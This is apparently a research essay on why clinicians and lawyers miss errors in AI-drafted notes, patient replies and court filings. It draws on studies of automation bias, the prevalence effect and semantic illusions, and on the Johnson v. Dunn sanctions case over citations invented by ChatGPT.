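Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed all 104 million notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. They found that 50.1% of the words were duplicated, counting a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Nearly half of the duplicated text came from another author's note, although some of that may reflect shared templates.

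Copied text is often still true, but it can go out of date. Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a sensible way to keep lasting information visible in a badly designed system. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) checked the copied passages in 173 intensive care notes against orders, scans and other records, and found errors in 86% of the notes. One passage, copied from a note two days earlier, read "No new imaging", although the patient had had two X-rays in the past 24 hours. A single reviewer did the checking. The study looked only at copied text, so it can't show that copied passages contain more errors than typed ones.

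Many clinical notes have few readers. In *Use of electronic clinical documentation*, Hripcsak, Vawdrey and colleagues (2011) used a hospital's computer logs to see who opened which notes. They found that 16% of the notes were never read and that 38% of nurses' notes went unread by other users.

Doctors don't read every part of a note with equal care. Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014, *What do physicians read (and ignore) in electronic progress notes?*) tracked the eye movements of ten hospital physicians as each read three notes. The physicians spent most of their time on the impression and plan, and read the medication list, vital signs and laboratory results very quickly, even when those sections were longer. When they summarised the patient aloud, as they would for a colleague taking over, only 9% of what they said came from outside the impression and plan.

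The medication list is also where auditors of AI scribes found the most errors. But the physicians in the eye-tracking study were reading to learn about a patient, and might read more carefully before signing their own notes. Time spent on a section is an imperfect measure of attention. A later eye-tracking experiment with seven readers found no link between how long they looked at a section and how much of it they repeated.

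### A contract clause without an agreed meaning

Government bonds have contained a *pari passu* clause, Latin for "in equal step", since at least the late nineteenth century. It typically ranks the bonds equally in right of payment with the issuer's other unsecured foreign debt. In a company's bonds the meaning is clear, because if the company goes bankrupt, its equally ranked creditors share what is left in proportion to what it owes them. But no court can liquidate a country, so it was never clear what the clause added to a government's promises.

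In September 2000 a Brussels court interpreted the pari passu (equal ranking) clause in a way that alarmed the market. Peru had agreed new terms with most of its creditors, but the hedge fund Elliott Associates had refused them. Elliott argued that, because all the debts ranked equally, Peru could not pay the others without also paying Elliott its proportional share. The court blocked the payments after hearing only Elliott's side, and Peru settled.

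Most specialists thought the ruling was wrong, yet lawyers kept putting the same wording in new bonds. The law professors Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott investigated why in their book *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*. Its first chapter, *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*, quotes a lawyer whose firm had software that let a junior colleague produce a standard bond contract in the three and a half minutes of the title. The vast majority of the lawyers they interviewed believed the clause made little or no sense in a government bond. Some kept it because they feared a court would interpret any change as an admission about older contracts, and others because they expected investors to penalise unusual wording.

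In 2011, creditors who had rejected Argentina's restructuring offer won with a similar argument about the clause and could then force a settlement worth billions of dollars, according to *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024). The paper also identifies seventeen kinds of aberrant wording that changed the meaning of standard terms in a random sample of government bonds. Some looked deliberate and others looked like mistakes. Lawyers typically discover such wording only when a default is near. They found more than half a dozen examples in Russia's bonds after the invasion of Ukraine made a default certain.

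The *pari passu* clause is good evidence that expert readers can leave a passage unexplained for decades, but weaker evidence that they don't notice it, because after 2000 the lawyers knew about the problem and had reasons for leaving the wording alone. *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu* (Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati, 2010) draws on interviews with over 200 lawyers and on contracts covering almost two centuries. Many of the lawyers described their profession as copying by rote, but the contracts were often tailored to the deal. An AI-drafted clause that nobody intended could still survive, as the mistakes in Russia's bonds did, because no one needs to know exactly what a clause means until there is a dispute.

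### Semantic illusions

Readers can accept a sentence that conflicts with something they know, which psychologists call a semantic illusion. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", even if they know that it was Noah.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises the 1981 experiments in which Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion. They warned people that some questions might be unanswerable, then included four questions like the one about Moses. People who had the relevant knowledge still answered 52.3% of them as if nothing were wrong. The rate fell to 26.5% when people instead judged whether a statement beginning with Moses was true or false. Replacing Moses with Nixon eliminated the illusion.

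One explanation, the partial-matching theory, is that readers compare only parts of a sentence with what they remember and accept it if enough fits. Moses is a biblical patriarch, so he fits a question about the ark well enough. A rival explanation is that people notice the mistake but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant to ask. To test this, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students a multiple-choice quiz and told them to choose "can't say", which was always an option, for unanswerable questions. The students still gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the distorted questions. Some of them probably didn't know the facts, because a separate group from the same student population had answered only about 70% of the underlying questions correctly. But the illusion persisted in three more experiments, one of which added a knowledge check. Offering money for correct answers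 reduced it only slightly.

Similar names make the illusion stronger. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay asked people what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. Most accepted the question, although they knew Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician.

The theory predicts that a clinician tends to miss a wrong detail that resembles the right one and suits the patient. When an AI scribe replaced the skin cream Cetraben with the antihistamine cetirizine, the names sounded alike and either treatment could suit a patient with itchy skin. A body temperature of 13.7°C should be easier to notice, just as people more easily notice the error in a question about Nixon taking animals onto the ark. A lawyer who knows a case well might still accept a sentence in a brief that gives the wrong court or says "reversed" instead of "affirmed".

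A lawyer who has never read a case has no stored knowledge for a false statement about it to contradict, so semantic illusions can't explain why lawyers miss invented cases or misstated holdings in decisions they haven't read. Expertise also weakens the illusion, according to research that Speckmann and Unkelbach cite, so results from students may overstate the problem for specialists. No published experiment seems to have tested the illusion with clinical notes or briefs, and the usual test sentence is a stand-alone trivia question rather than a line in a long document.

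Speckmann and Unkelbach also cite a finding by Song and Schwarz that the illusion weakens when the text is harder to read. This suggests that polished AI prose could encourage careless reading, but a closely related finding has failed to replicate. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined an experiment in which a hard-to-read font seemed to make people think more carefully with 16 attempts to repeat it, and found no overall effect. That result concerns mathematical puzzles, so it doesn't refute Song and Schwarz, but it is a reason to be cautious about blaming fluent prose for missed errors.

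### Proofreading familiar text

Laboratory evidence only partly supports the common claim that writers can't proofread their own work because they see what they meant to write. In *Proofreading Familiar Text* (1983), Levy found that reading a correct version of a passage first helped people find errors in another version. But in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (1993), Daneman and Stainton found that students were worse at finding errors in essays they had recently written than in other people's, though the difference shrank after a two-week delay.

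Readers seem to miss errors more because they wrote the text than because they have seen it before. If so, a lawyer should be more likely to miss a wrong word in a standard-of-review paragraph they wrote years ago and still reuse than in a new paragraph by a chatbot. If an AI draft contains both kinds of paragraph, the lawyer might skim the old one without noticing that the AI had changed it.

This cause has the weakest connection to AI errors. Proofreading experiments mostly use misspellings and wrong words, which a reader can find without looking anything up, whereas the errors in AI drafts are usually false statements in correctly spelled text. Levy's result suggests that reading many similar notes doesn't necessarily make clinicians worse at spotting a garbled one, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a record of a normal chest examination that never happened.

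### The prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in an image, a task similar to an airport baggage check. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When 10% of the images had one, they missed 16%, and at 1% they missed 30%. When tools were that rare, the volunteers often stopped looking in less time than they normally needed to find one.

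Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of sentences in AI-drafted notes were false, which is close to the rate in the tool experiment's rarest condition. But a clinician might judge the note as a whole, and Fox and colleagues found an error in almost a third of the notes they audited. Nobody knows which rate matters for a person reading prose. The effect predicts that signers will miss any kind of rare error, including invented citations from a tool that seldom invents them.

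The volunteers' results also suggest that more accurate drafting software helps less than its error rate implies. Suppose an improved scribe lowers the share of false sentences from 10% to 1%, and signers miss them at the same rates as volunteers missed tools. In 10,000 sentences, the old scribe would make 1,000 errors and signers would miss 160 (16%). The improved scribe would make 100 errors and signers would miss 30 (30%). Errors reaching the record would fall by a factor of about five instead of ten, which is still a large improvement.

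Other researchers have disputed the cause of the effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. They concluded that many people had seen the target but pressed "no" out of habit. Wolfe's group then used harder images and found that many misses remained even when people could correct themselves. A clinician who signs thirty notes in a row could likewise fail to see an error, or see it but click "sign" out of habit.

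The best evidence from professional work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where half of the images showed cancer. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues varied how common abnormalities were in chest X-rays and found no significant effect, but the abnormalities were never as rare as cancer is in routine screening.

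Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, ran the closest test of whether people miss more problems in text when the problems are rare. They gave each participant 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Reading a long document for false statements is a different task, and no experiment seems to have varied how often an AI scribe or legal tool is wrong and measured how many errors the signer misses.

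### Automation bias and complacency

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews several decades of research on people who supervise machines, mostly pilots and students in simulators. It distinguishes complacency from automation bias. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than one should, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking or judgement. Both affect experts as well as beginners.

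In the classic experiment on complacency (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group and alternated between high and low for another. The constant-reliability group noticed only 33% of the faults the system missed, while the other group noticed 82%. Complacency disappeared when monitoring the engines was people's only task.

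*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment with students in a flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. The aid failed to flag some important events. Students who had it responded to only 59% of these events, while students without it responded to 97%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

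These results suggest that busy signers will miss more errors than they would if reviewing were their only task, and that a long run of good drafts will make them check less. This applies to almost any false statement that can be caught only by checking the source, from an ECG that nobody performed to a case that does not exist. The students in the simulator could check the gauges at a glance, but a clinician has to search a transcript, if one still exists, and a lawyer has to open and read a decision, so both are more tempted to skip the check.

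Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argued that missed failures don't prove complacency, because even an ideal supervisor would check a reliable machine only occasionally and would therefore miss some of them. To call someone complacent, a researcher must first work out how often that person should have checked. This is difficult for clinical notes, where each check takes time from patients. It is easier for court filings, because a lawyer's duty to read the cited authorities does not depend on how reliable the drafting tool is.

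Results from two newer studies of chatbot users fit automation bias. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that users overestimated how accurate the models' answers were, and that longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output. However, the first study used quiz questions, and the second relied on people's own descriptions of how they think. Researchers have tested physicians more directly by planting errors in AI drafts.

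Automation bias can't be the whole explanation, because doctors were signing unsupported examination findings before AI drafted their notes, both in templated notes and in notes that human scribes helped write. Some of what looks like trust in AI may be an older habit of skipping the routine parts.

### Recognising a false statement and recalling a missing one

If a draft note falsely lists an aspirin allergy, the clinician only has to recognise that the patient never mentioned one. If the draft leaves out a real aspirin allergy, the clinician has to recall it without a prompt. Biro argues that omissions may therefore be the hardest scribe errors to catch, especially if the clinician sees several more patients before reviewing the note. Biro offers this as an interpretation and did not test it.

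Research on memory for conversation makes the argument plausible. Stafford and Daly (1984), in *Conversational Memory*, asked pairs of people to write down everything they could remember of a conversation minutes after it ended. The participants recalled about a tenth of what they had discussed. In a follow-up by Stafford and colleagues, recall was much lower after a month. A physician listens for particular facts and probably remembers the important ones better than a student remembers small talk. The details a physician is most likely to forget are those that seemed minor at the time, such as a medicine the patient mentioned in passing.

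Recognition is usually easier than recall, but it may fail for the statements that belong in every note. Brewer and Treyens (1981), in *Role of Schemata in Memory for Places*, left 30 students alone in an academic's office for about half a minute, then asked them to describe it from memory. Nine remembered seeing books, although the office had none. They seem to have filled gaps in their memory with what such an office normally contains. A clinician who reads "lungs clear" in a draft note that evening may likewise falsely remember listening to the patient's chest, because listening to chests is routine. A mistaken aspirin allergy should be easier to reject because it is less usual.

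Delay should therefore make both omissions and routine fabrications harder to notice. It could help slightly if the clinician wrote part of the note, since Daneman and Stainton's students found more errors in their own essays after two weeks, but they were looking for errors visible on the page.

People can find omissions while their memory is fresh, as Biro's residents did just after reading the consultations aloud. The study had no group that reviewed the notes later, so it didn't measure how much worse residents would have done at the end of a clinic. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, also state that omissions can be difficult to detect in routine review, but they tested software for finding omissions, not how well clinicians find them. The companies that sell AI scribes could study this with their own users, but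 few provide systematic evidence on how clinicians detect errors in the drafts, according to Biro, Pines and colleagues (2026) in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*.

Memory is less helpful for catching omissions in a brief. A lawyer who has read an unfavourable decision might notice that the draft doesn't cite it, but a lawyer who never found the decision can discover the omission only through new research, however carefully they read the draft.

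## What happens when clinicians check AI drafts

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Joshua Biro and colleagues, April 2025) reports an experiment on whether doctors correct errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Nobody seems to have published the same test with clinical notes.

### Four errors in 18 drafts

The participants were 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each of them reviewed 18 fictitious messages of the kind patients send through a hospital's website, along with an AI-drafted reply to each, and could edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

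- a typo in the name of a medicine;
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply with general advice about stomach viruses, although the child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis.

For each of the four faulty drafts, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the error adequately, according to epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average and that only one addressed all four.

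Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the faulty draft unedited. In each case, at least four others edited the draft but did not fix the error.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced mental workload, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. At least four physicians therefore found the drafts trustworthy without agreeing that they were accurate. At least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts were safe had just sent a patient an error.

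Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This fits the research on automation bias, but the experiment didn't vary the share of faulty drafts, so it can't confirm the explanation. It also had no group that answered the messages without AI. Some of these physicians might have missed the blood clot without an AI draft, although they couldn't have copied a typo from one. The sample was also small. If 13 of 20 people miss an error, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

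Draft replies to patient messages are in one way easier to check than draft notes, because the patient's message is short and the physician can read it next to the draft. But unlike a physician signing a clinical note, the physician answering a message has not seen the patient that day.

The two most dangerous errors resembled ones that GPT-4 had made in a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, in which it drafted replies to questions from 100 simulated cancer patients. Radiation oncologists judged 58.3% of the drafts fit to send without editing, according to Medical Xpress (2024), but thought that 7.1% could put the patient at risk and 0.6% could risk death, usually because GPT-4 had not urgently told the patient to get medical care. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* recommends keeping a "doctor in the loop", but the 20 physicians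 in Biro's later study had that role and missed most of the errors.

Those percentages describe an old model. A more lasting result is that the replies doctors wrote by hand differed significantly in content from both the AI drafts and the replies they wrote with AI help. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* treats this as early evidence of anchoring, in which people stay too close to an initial suggestion. Anchoring could explain why a doctor would polish a reply about stomach viruses without asking whether the child had one.

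### Whether omissions are harder to catch

Biro argued that omissions may be the hardest scribe errors to notice because the reviewer has to remember what was left out, and O'Kane and colleagues report similar concerns from several simulation studies. But Fox and colleagues point out that physicians in the message experiment caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

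The experiment is weak evidence that omissions and objective errors are equally hard to catch. It had only four errors, and the omissions seem to be the blood clot and the ketoacidosis. Five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis, and no error had more than seven adequate corrections, so one or two physicians could have changed the result. The objective errors weren't especially easy to catch either; outdated vaccination guidance, for example, looks wrong only to someone who knows the current guidance.

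Both claims could also be true, because the message task required little memory. The child's symptoms were on the screen, so a physician needed medical knowledge and attention to see that the reply ignored them.

Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found only 50.4% of the omissions even with the source document beside them. Fox and colleagues consider that figure an optimistic upper bound. In another study they cite, twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports and caught 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. A missing word often leaves a broken sentence, so that task is easier than noticing that a note omits an allergy.

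No experiment seems to have tested the memory argument directly. Researchers could do so by giving clinicians draft notes from their own consultations, some with a false allergy added and some with a real one removed, and having half the clinicians review their drafts immediately and the other half at the end of the day.

### Faulty advice on a diagnosis

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial on diagnosis, which NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. The physicians given the faulty suggestions did significantly worse on a combined score for diagnostic reasoning.

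About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger than the difference between the groups. But because the other group's correct advice may have raised its scores, the difference doesn't show how much worse doctors do with bad advice than with none. The trial also can't show whether training helped, because everyone had taken the programme, but it does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from faulty advice.

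The trial is good evidence that trained physicians can follow a fluent wrong answer, but it gives little idea of how many false lines they would find in a note, because diagnosis differs from checking a document. A doctor can test a wrong diagnosis against the patient's symptoms and results. Medical knowledge is much less useful against a draft that records clear lungs in a patient with a sprained ankle. That finding is plausible whether or not anyone listened to the chest, so the doctor has to remember what happened. However, the doctor was in the room, and whether an examination took place is usually a simpler question than what is wrong with the patient.

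### An invented splint

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 past cases. These notes are written when a patient leaves the department and record their treatment and future plans. The physicians first wrote the notes manually. After an hour's break, they went through the same cases in a new order, editing drafts from a language model. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32 seconds.

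The team searched the 50 unedited drafts for errors and found one fabrication, a note of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced physician left it in.

The last detail is weak evidence that experience matters, because if one physician in six misses an error by pure chance, it will be the least experienced one a sixth of the time. The conditions were also unusually favourable for catching errors, because every physician had already written up the same patient without AI, whereas in ordinary use physicians start from the AI draft.

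Six drafts had omissions. Song and colleagues checked the notes that physicians had written by hand for the same cases and found that 21 of the 36 left out the same item, which suggests that most of the missing details were minor. They don't report how often the physicians restored the missing items when editing the drafts, so the study has no catch rate for omissions, only for one fabrication.

Three other emergency physicians rated the notes without knowing how each was written. They scored the edited notes higher than the handwritten ones for completeness, correctness and conciseness. Editing shortened the drafts, but the raters scored the unedited versions higher still for correctness (4.45 out of 5, against 4.38 after editing) and completeness (4.34 against 4.23). These differences are tiny, the raters agreed poorly about correctness, and the gap was no longer significant when the team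 counted only the first rating of each case. Still, there was no sign that editing made the drafts more correct overall.

### What physicians noticed in a pilot

At UC Davis Health in California, 31 volunteer physicians used an ambient scribe for 7,545 clinic notes in July and August 2024. The hospital system asked each physician to rate 20 of their drafts, but the median physician rated 11 despite regular reminders. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the ratings for the resulting 356 notes. For each kind of error, the physician estimated the harm it could do if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

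| Kind of error | Notes with the error | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination (made up by the AI) | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion (discussed, but wrong or misattributed) | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were the most common type of error, but invented content was about twice as likely to be serious. Nineteen notes (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. Examples at these levels include an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a statement that the patient had diabetes. If the rated notes were typical, the pilot produced about 400 drafts with errors this serious.

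Physicians noticed all of these errors while filling in a survey that asked about each kind by name. Nobody compared the drafts with the recordings, so the table leaves out any errors the physicians overlooked. Taylor and colleagues also don't report whether the physicians corrected the errors they found, though a physician would presumably fix an unwanted aspirin prescription.

The pilot complicates the argument about omissions, because physicians reported more omissions than anything else even though half of the ratings came more than 3.9 hours after the visit. So physicians can notice omissions hours later if someone asks them to look. The question was broad, covering anything the physician "would have included" in a note written without AI, and some of the 64 omissions may be matters of taste. No one knows how many omissions the physicians forgot.

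Error totals can leave out false routine lines. One draft contained advice on substance abuse that the clinician had never given. The physician who spotted it did not regard it as a risk, and it was rated 0. The table's totals include only errors rated 1 to 5, so this fabrication isn't among the 41 hallucinations. It may well have been harmless to the patient's treatment, but the note would lead a later reader to think that counselling had taken place.

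### What clinicians change, and why

At the University of California, Irvine, Guo and colleagues categorised the changes that 73 clinicians made to AI drafts in 200 notes. They found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, about nine per note, and grouped neighbouring changes into 713 edits, each of which could fall into several categories.

| What the edit concerned | Share of edits |
|---|---|
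| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Name, age and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Medical or everyday wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Tone and politeness | 3.1% |

Most edits therefore changed clinical content rather than style. Medication edits often supplied or corrected a dose, and clinicians also removed symptoms that had no basis in the visit. This is reassuring because it shows that clinicians read the drafts and alter facts in them. However, some edits to clinical content make a true statement more precise rather than correct an error, as when a neurologist changes "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy".

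A larger limitation for studying missed errors is that comparing the draft with the final text can't reveal errors that clinicians left unchanged. The sample also didn't include notes that clinicians signed without any edits.

In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same group interviewed 30 clinicians who used Abridge, most of them heavily, about why they made such edits. Seventeen said they edited to keep the record accurate. More said they edited to provide detail their specialty needs (25), to meet billing, legal and evidential requirements (25), and to make notes professional and quick to read (26).

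Some of the errors they described were serious. One draft gave a patient the transplant history of the patient's spouse. Another included a conversation about a different patient's chemotherapy, which a nurse had come into the room to discuss while the scribe was recording. A doctor who knows the patient can easily recognise these mistakes, but the chemotherapy would look ordinary to a colleague in an oncology clinic.

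Other edits had little to do with errors. One clinician explained that "black stool" should become "patient denies melena", using the medical term. An oncologist listed details of the consent discussion because billing required them, and a neurosurgeon made sure the history showed enough weeks of physical therapy for an insurer to approve an operation. Several clinicians added negative findings that they said they had asked about and the AI had missed. These additions may have been correct, but nobody checked them against a recording. Such edits can introduce false statements, since the emergency residents in Berdahl and colleagues' study often documented negatives that the audio did not support.

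In interviews, many clinicians complained about hardening, where a draft turns a possibility into a fact. One said that when "I say 'possibly this'", the AI records it as definite, and others described adding "likely" or "low suspicion" partly as legal protection. But only 29 of the 713 edits changed the degree of certainty. Hardening might be rarer than the complaints suggest, or clinicians might usually leave it uncorrected. The difference could also come from the samples, since the edits covered two products and the interviews covered one.

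### Why an edit rate is not a catch rate

Vendors can easily calculate how much of a draft a clinician changed, and hospitals may take the result as a sign of careful review. In the UC Davis pilot, the vendor supplied this figure for 960 notes. Physicians left 143 of them (14.9%) unedited and changed 9.0% of the words in the median note.

Measuring how well review works requires a different figure, the catch rate, which is the share of the draft's errors that the signer corrected. Suppose a 400-word draft contains two errors: a normal ear examination that never happened and a wrong dose. One doctor changes 120 words of the history to suit their own style but leaves both errors, for an edit rate of 30% and a catch rate of zero. Another deletes "ears normal" and corrects the number in the dose, changing only three words, for an edit rate of less than 1% and a catch rate of 100%.

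Something like the first case may have happened at UC Davis. Otolaryngologists (ear, nose and throat specialists) rated 26 of their drafts and reported no concerns. Yet in the 21 otolaryngology notes with editing data, the median share of words changed was 34.4%, the highest of any specialty with data and about four times the figure for family doctors. They may have wanted notes in a different form. However, only three otolaryngologists took part, and the rated drafts and the notes with editing data may not be the same ones.

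The unedited notes are just as hard to interpret. They might contain errors that nobody looked for, or the drafts might have been good enough to sign. Physicians reported no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so all 143 unedited notes could have been among those. Individual physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and differences in the software's accuracy alone can't explain so wide a range.

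Edit rates may be more useful for following one clinician over time. Taylor and colleagues propose monitoring the share of unedited notes for early signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant. Fox and colleagues report that delegates at an MHRA workshop raised the same worry. If a doctor who used to change 15% of each draft now changes 1%, a hospital has reason to investigate. The doctor may have stopped reading the drafts, or the vendor may have fixed what the doctor used to change, so the hospital would have to compare some notes with their recordings.

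### Errors left in signed notes

No published study seems to have counted the errors that remain in signed notes drafted by an ambient scribe. Fox and colleagues say the obvious next step after their audit is to study which errors clinicians catch when they sign. In August 2026, Sorin and Klang were still asking researchers to follow errors from the visit through the draft and the signed note into later referrals, orders and summaries (*AI Scribe Safety*). They point out that a wrong dose in a signed note can reappear in the next medication list, and that other AI tools may use the note as a source.

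Some errors do get through, as the cases collected by Healthwatch England show. Applying the two-thirds miss rate from Biro's experiment to the 5.3% of drafts with serious errors at UC Davis would not show how many, because the 5.3% includes only drafts with errors that physicians noticed. An estimate would require the total number of serious errors in the drafts, including those nobody noticed.

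O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition, an older technology, from 63.6% to 7.8%. Presumably these are percentages of notes, in which case about one in eight of the affected notes still had such an error after review. The reduction is encouraging, but it may not carry over to AI drafts, because speech recognition doesn't fill empty sections, and a doctor who dictated the note has already decided what belongs in it.

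A study of AI scribes would need the recording, the draft and the signed note from each visit. Before seeing the clinician's edits, a reviewer would list the errors in the draft, then check which ones remained in the signed note and look for new ones the clinician had introduced. Irvine has already matched drafts with final notes on a large scale, but recordings are harder to get because many services delete them. The sample would also have to be large. If 5% of drafts have a serious error, 200 visits would yield only about ten such drafts. A hospital would need around 2,000 visits to find a hundred and estimate with any precision what share of the errors its clinicians catch.

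## How false filings got past lawyers and judges

Lawyers who cite an invented case in a filing often have to explain how it happened, which clinicians who sign a false note seldom have to do. A judge who suspects false citations can issue an order to show cause, which requires the lawyers to explain why they should not face sanctions. Their answers are often sworn, and some describe the drafting almost hour by hour, including who wrote which passage and what each reader looked at.

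### Citations added by a supervisor

In May 2025, lawyers at Butler Snow filed two motions in a prisoner's lawsuit against Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. Both concerned discovery, when the parties exchange evidence before trial. The first asked for permission to question the plaintiff, Frankie Johnson, under oath, because the rules require the court's permission to question anyone in prison this way. Johnson had already agreed to be questioned and objected only to the date. The second asked the court to make him answer written questions and produce documents.

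In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama reconstructed how two motions were drafted. William Cranford wrote them and sent them to his two supervisors. One supervisor, the partner Matthew Reeves, wanted support for two ordinary propositions: that discovery can go ahead while other discovery disputes are unresolved, and that boilerplate objections to discovery requests are ineffective. He asked ChatGPT for cases, then added four citations to the first motion and one to the second without looking any of them up.

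All five citations were false. The Westlaw number given for *Wilson v. Jackson* leads to a maritime injury case. *Kelley v. City of Birmingham* was supposedly a 2021 ruling on the timing of a deposition, but the only case of that name the judge could find was a 1939 appeal about a traffic offence.

Cranford normally checked a supervisor's revisions for factual accuracy, fixed any typos and left the citations alone. Reeves's edits to the first motion arrived as tracked changes, so Cranford could see which citations were new. The edits to the second arrived as plain text. Cranford did not look up any of the new citations in either motion, and he filed both under his own electronic signature.

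The other supervisor, William Lunsford, never reviewed the first motion. He received the second on a Sunday evening and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. By his own account, he concentrated on the facts and the bold headings and did not study the authorities because Reeves had already gone through the draft. He would not have expected Cranford to check them either. In their group, whoever adds an authority is responsible for its accuracy, and most authorities the supervisors add come from earlier briefs in similar cases.

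This arrangement seems to have worked until Reeves used ChatGPT. After the hearing, Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check the filings in 40 Alabama and Eleventh Circuit cases in which any of the lawyers involved had appeared since April 2023. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. They found no other fabricated authority, and every real one had some bearing on the point it was cited for. Cranford was therefore in much the same position as the flight-simulator volunteers whose automated system had a constant reliability. Long experience had given him little reason to check, and Reeves did not tell him that these citations came from ChatGPT.

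Since June 2023, Butler Snow had required written permission for this kind of research and a full check of the results. Reeves knew the rule and broke it. Each motion listed four lawyers, but one was an associate who had only been copied on the emails, and Cranford had listed another by mistake. None of the four had opened the cited cases.

Johnson's lawyers found the false citations when they responded to the first motion, eight days after Cranford filed it. Butler Snow later pointed out that real cases supported the same propositions. The judge called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanctions, reasoning that doing so would tempt other lawyers who are confident of their legal conclusions to use AI without checking. Such confidence may also explain why nobody at the firm checked the citations, since a lawyer who knows that boilerplate objections fail would learn little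 from reading a case cited for that point.

### Signers who did not read the filing

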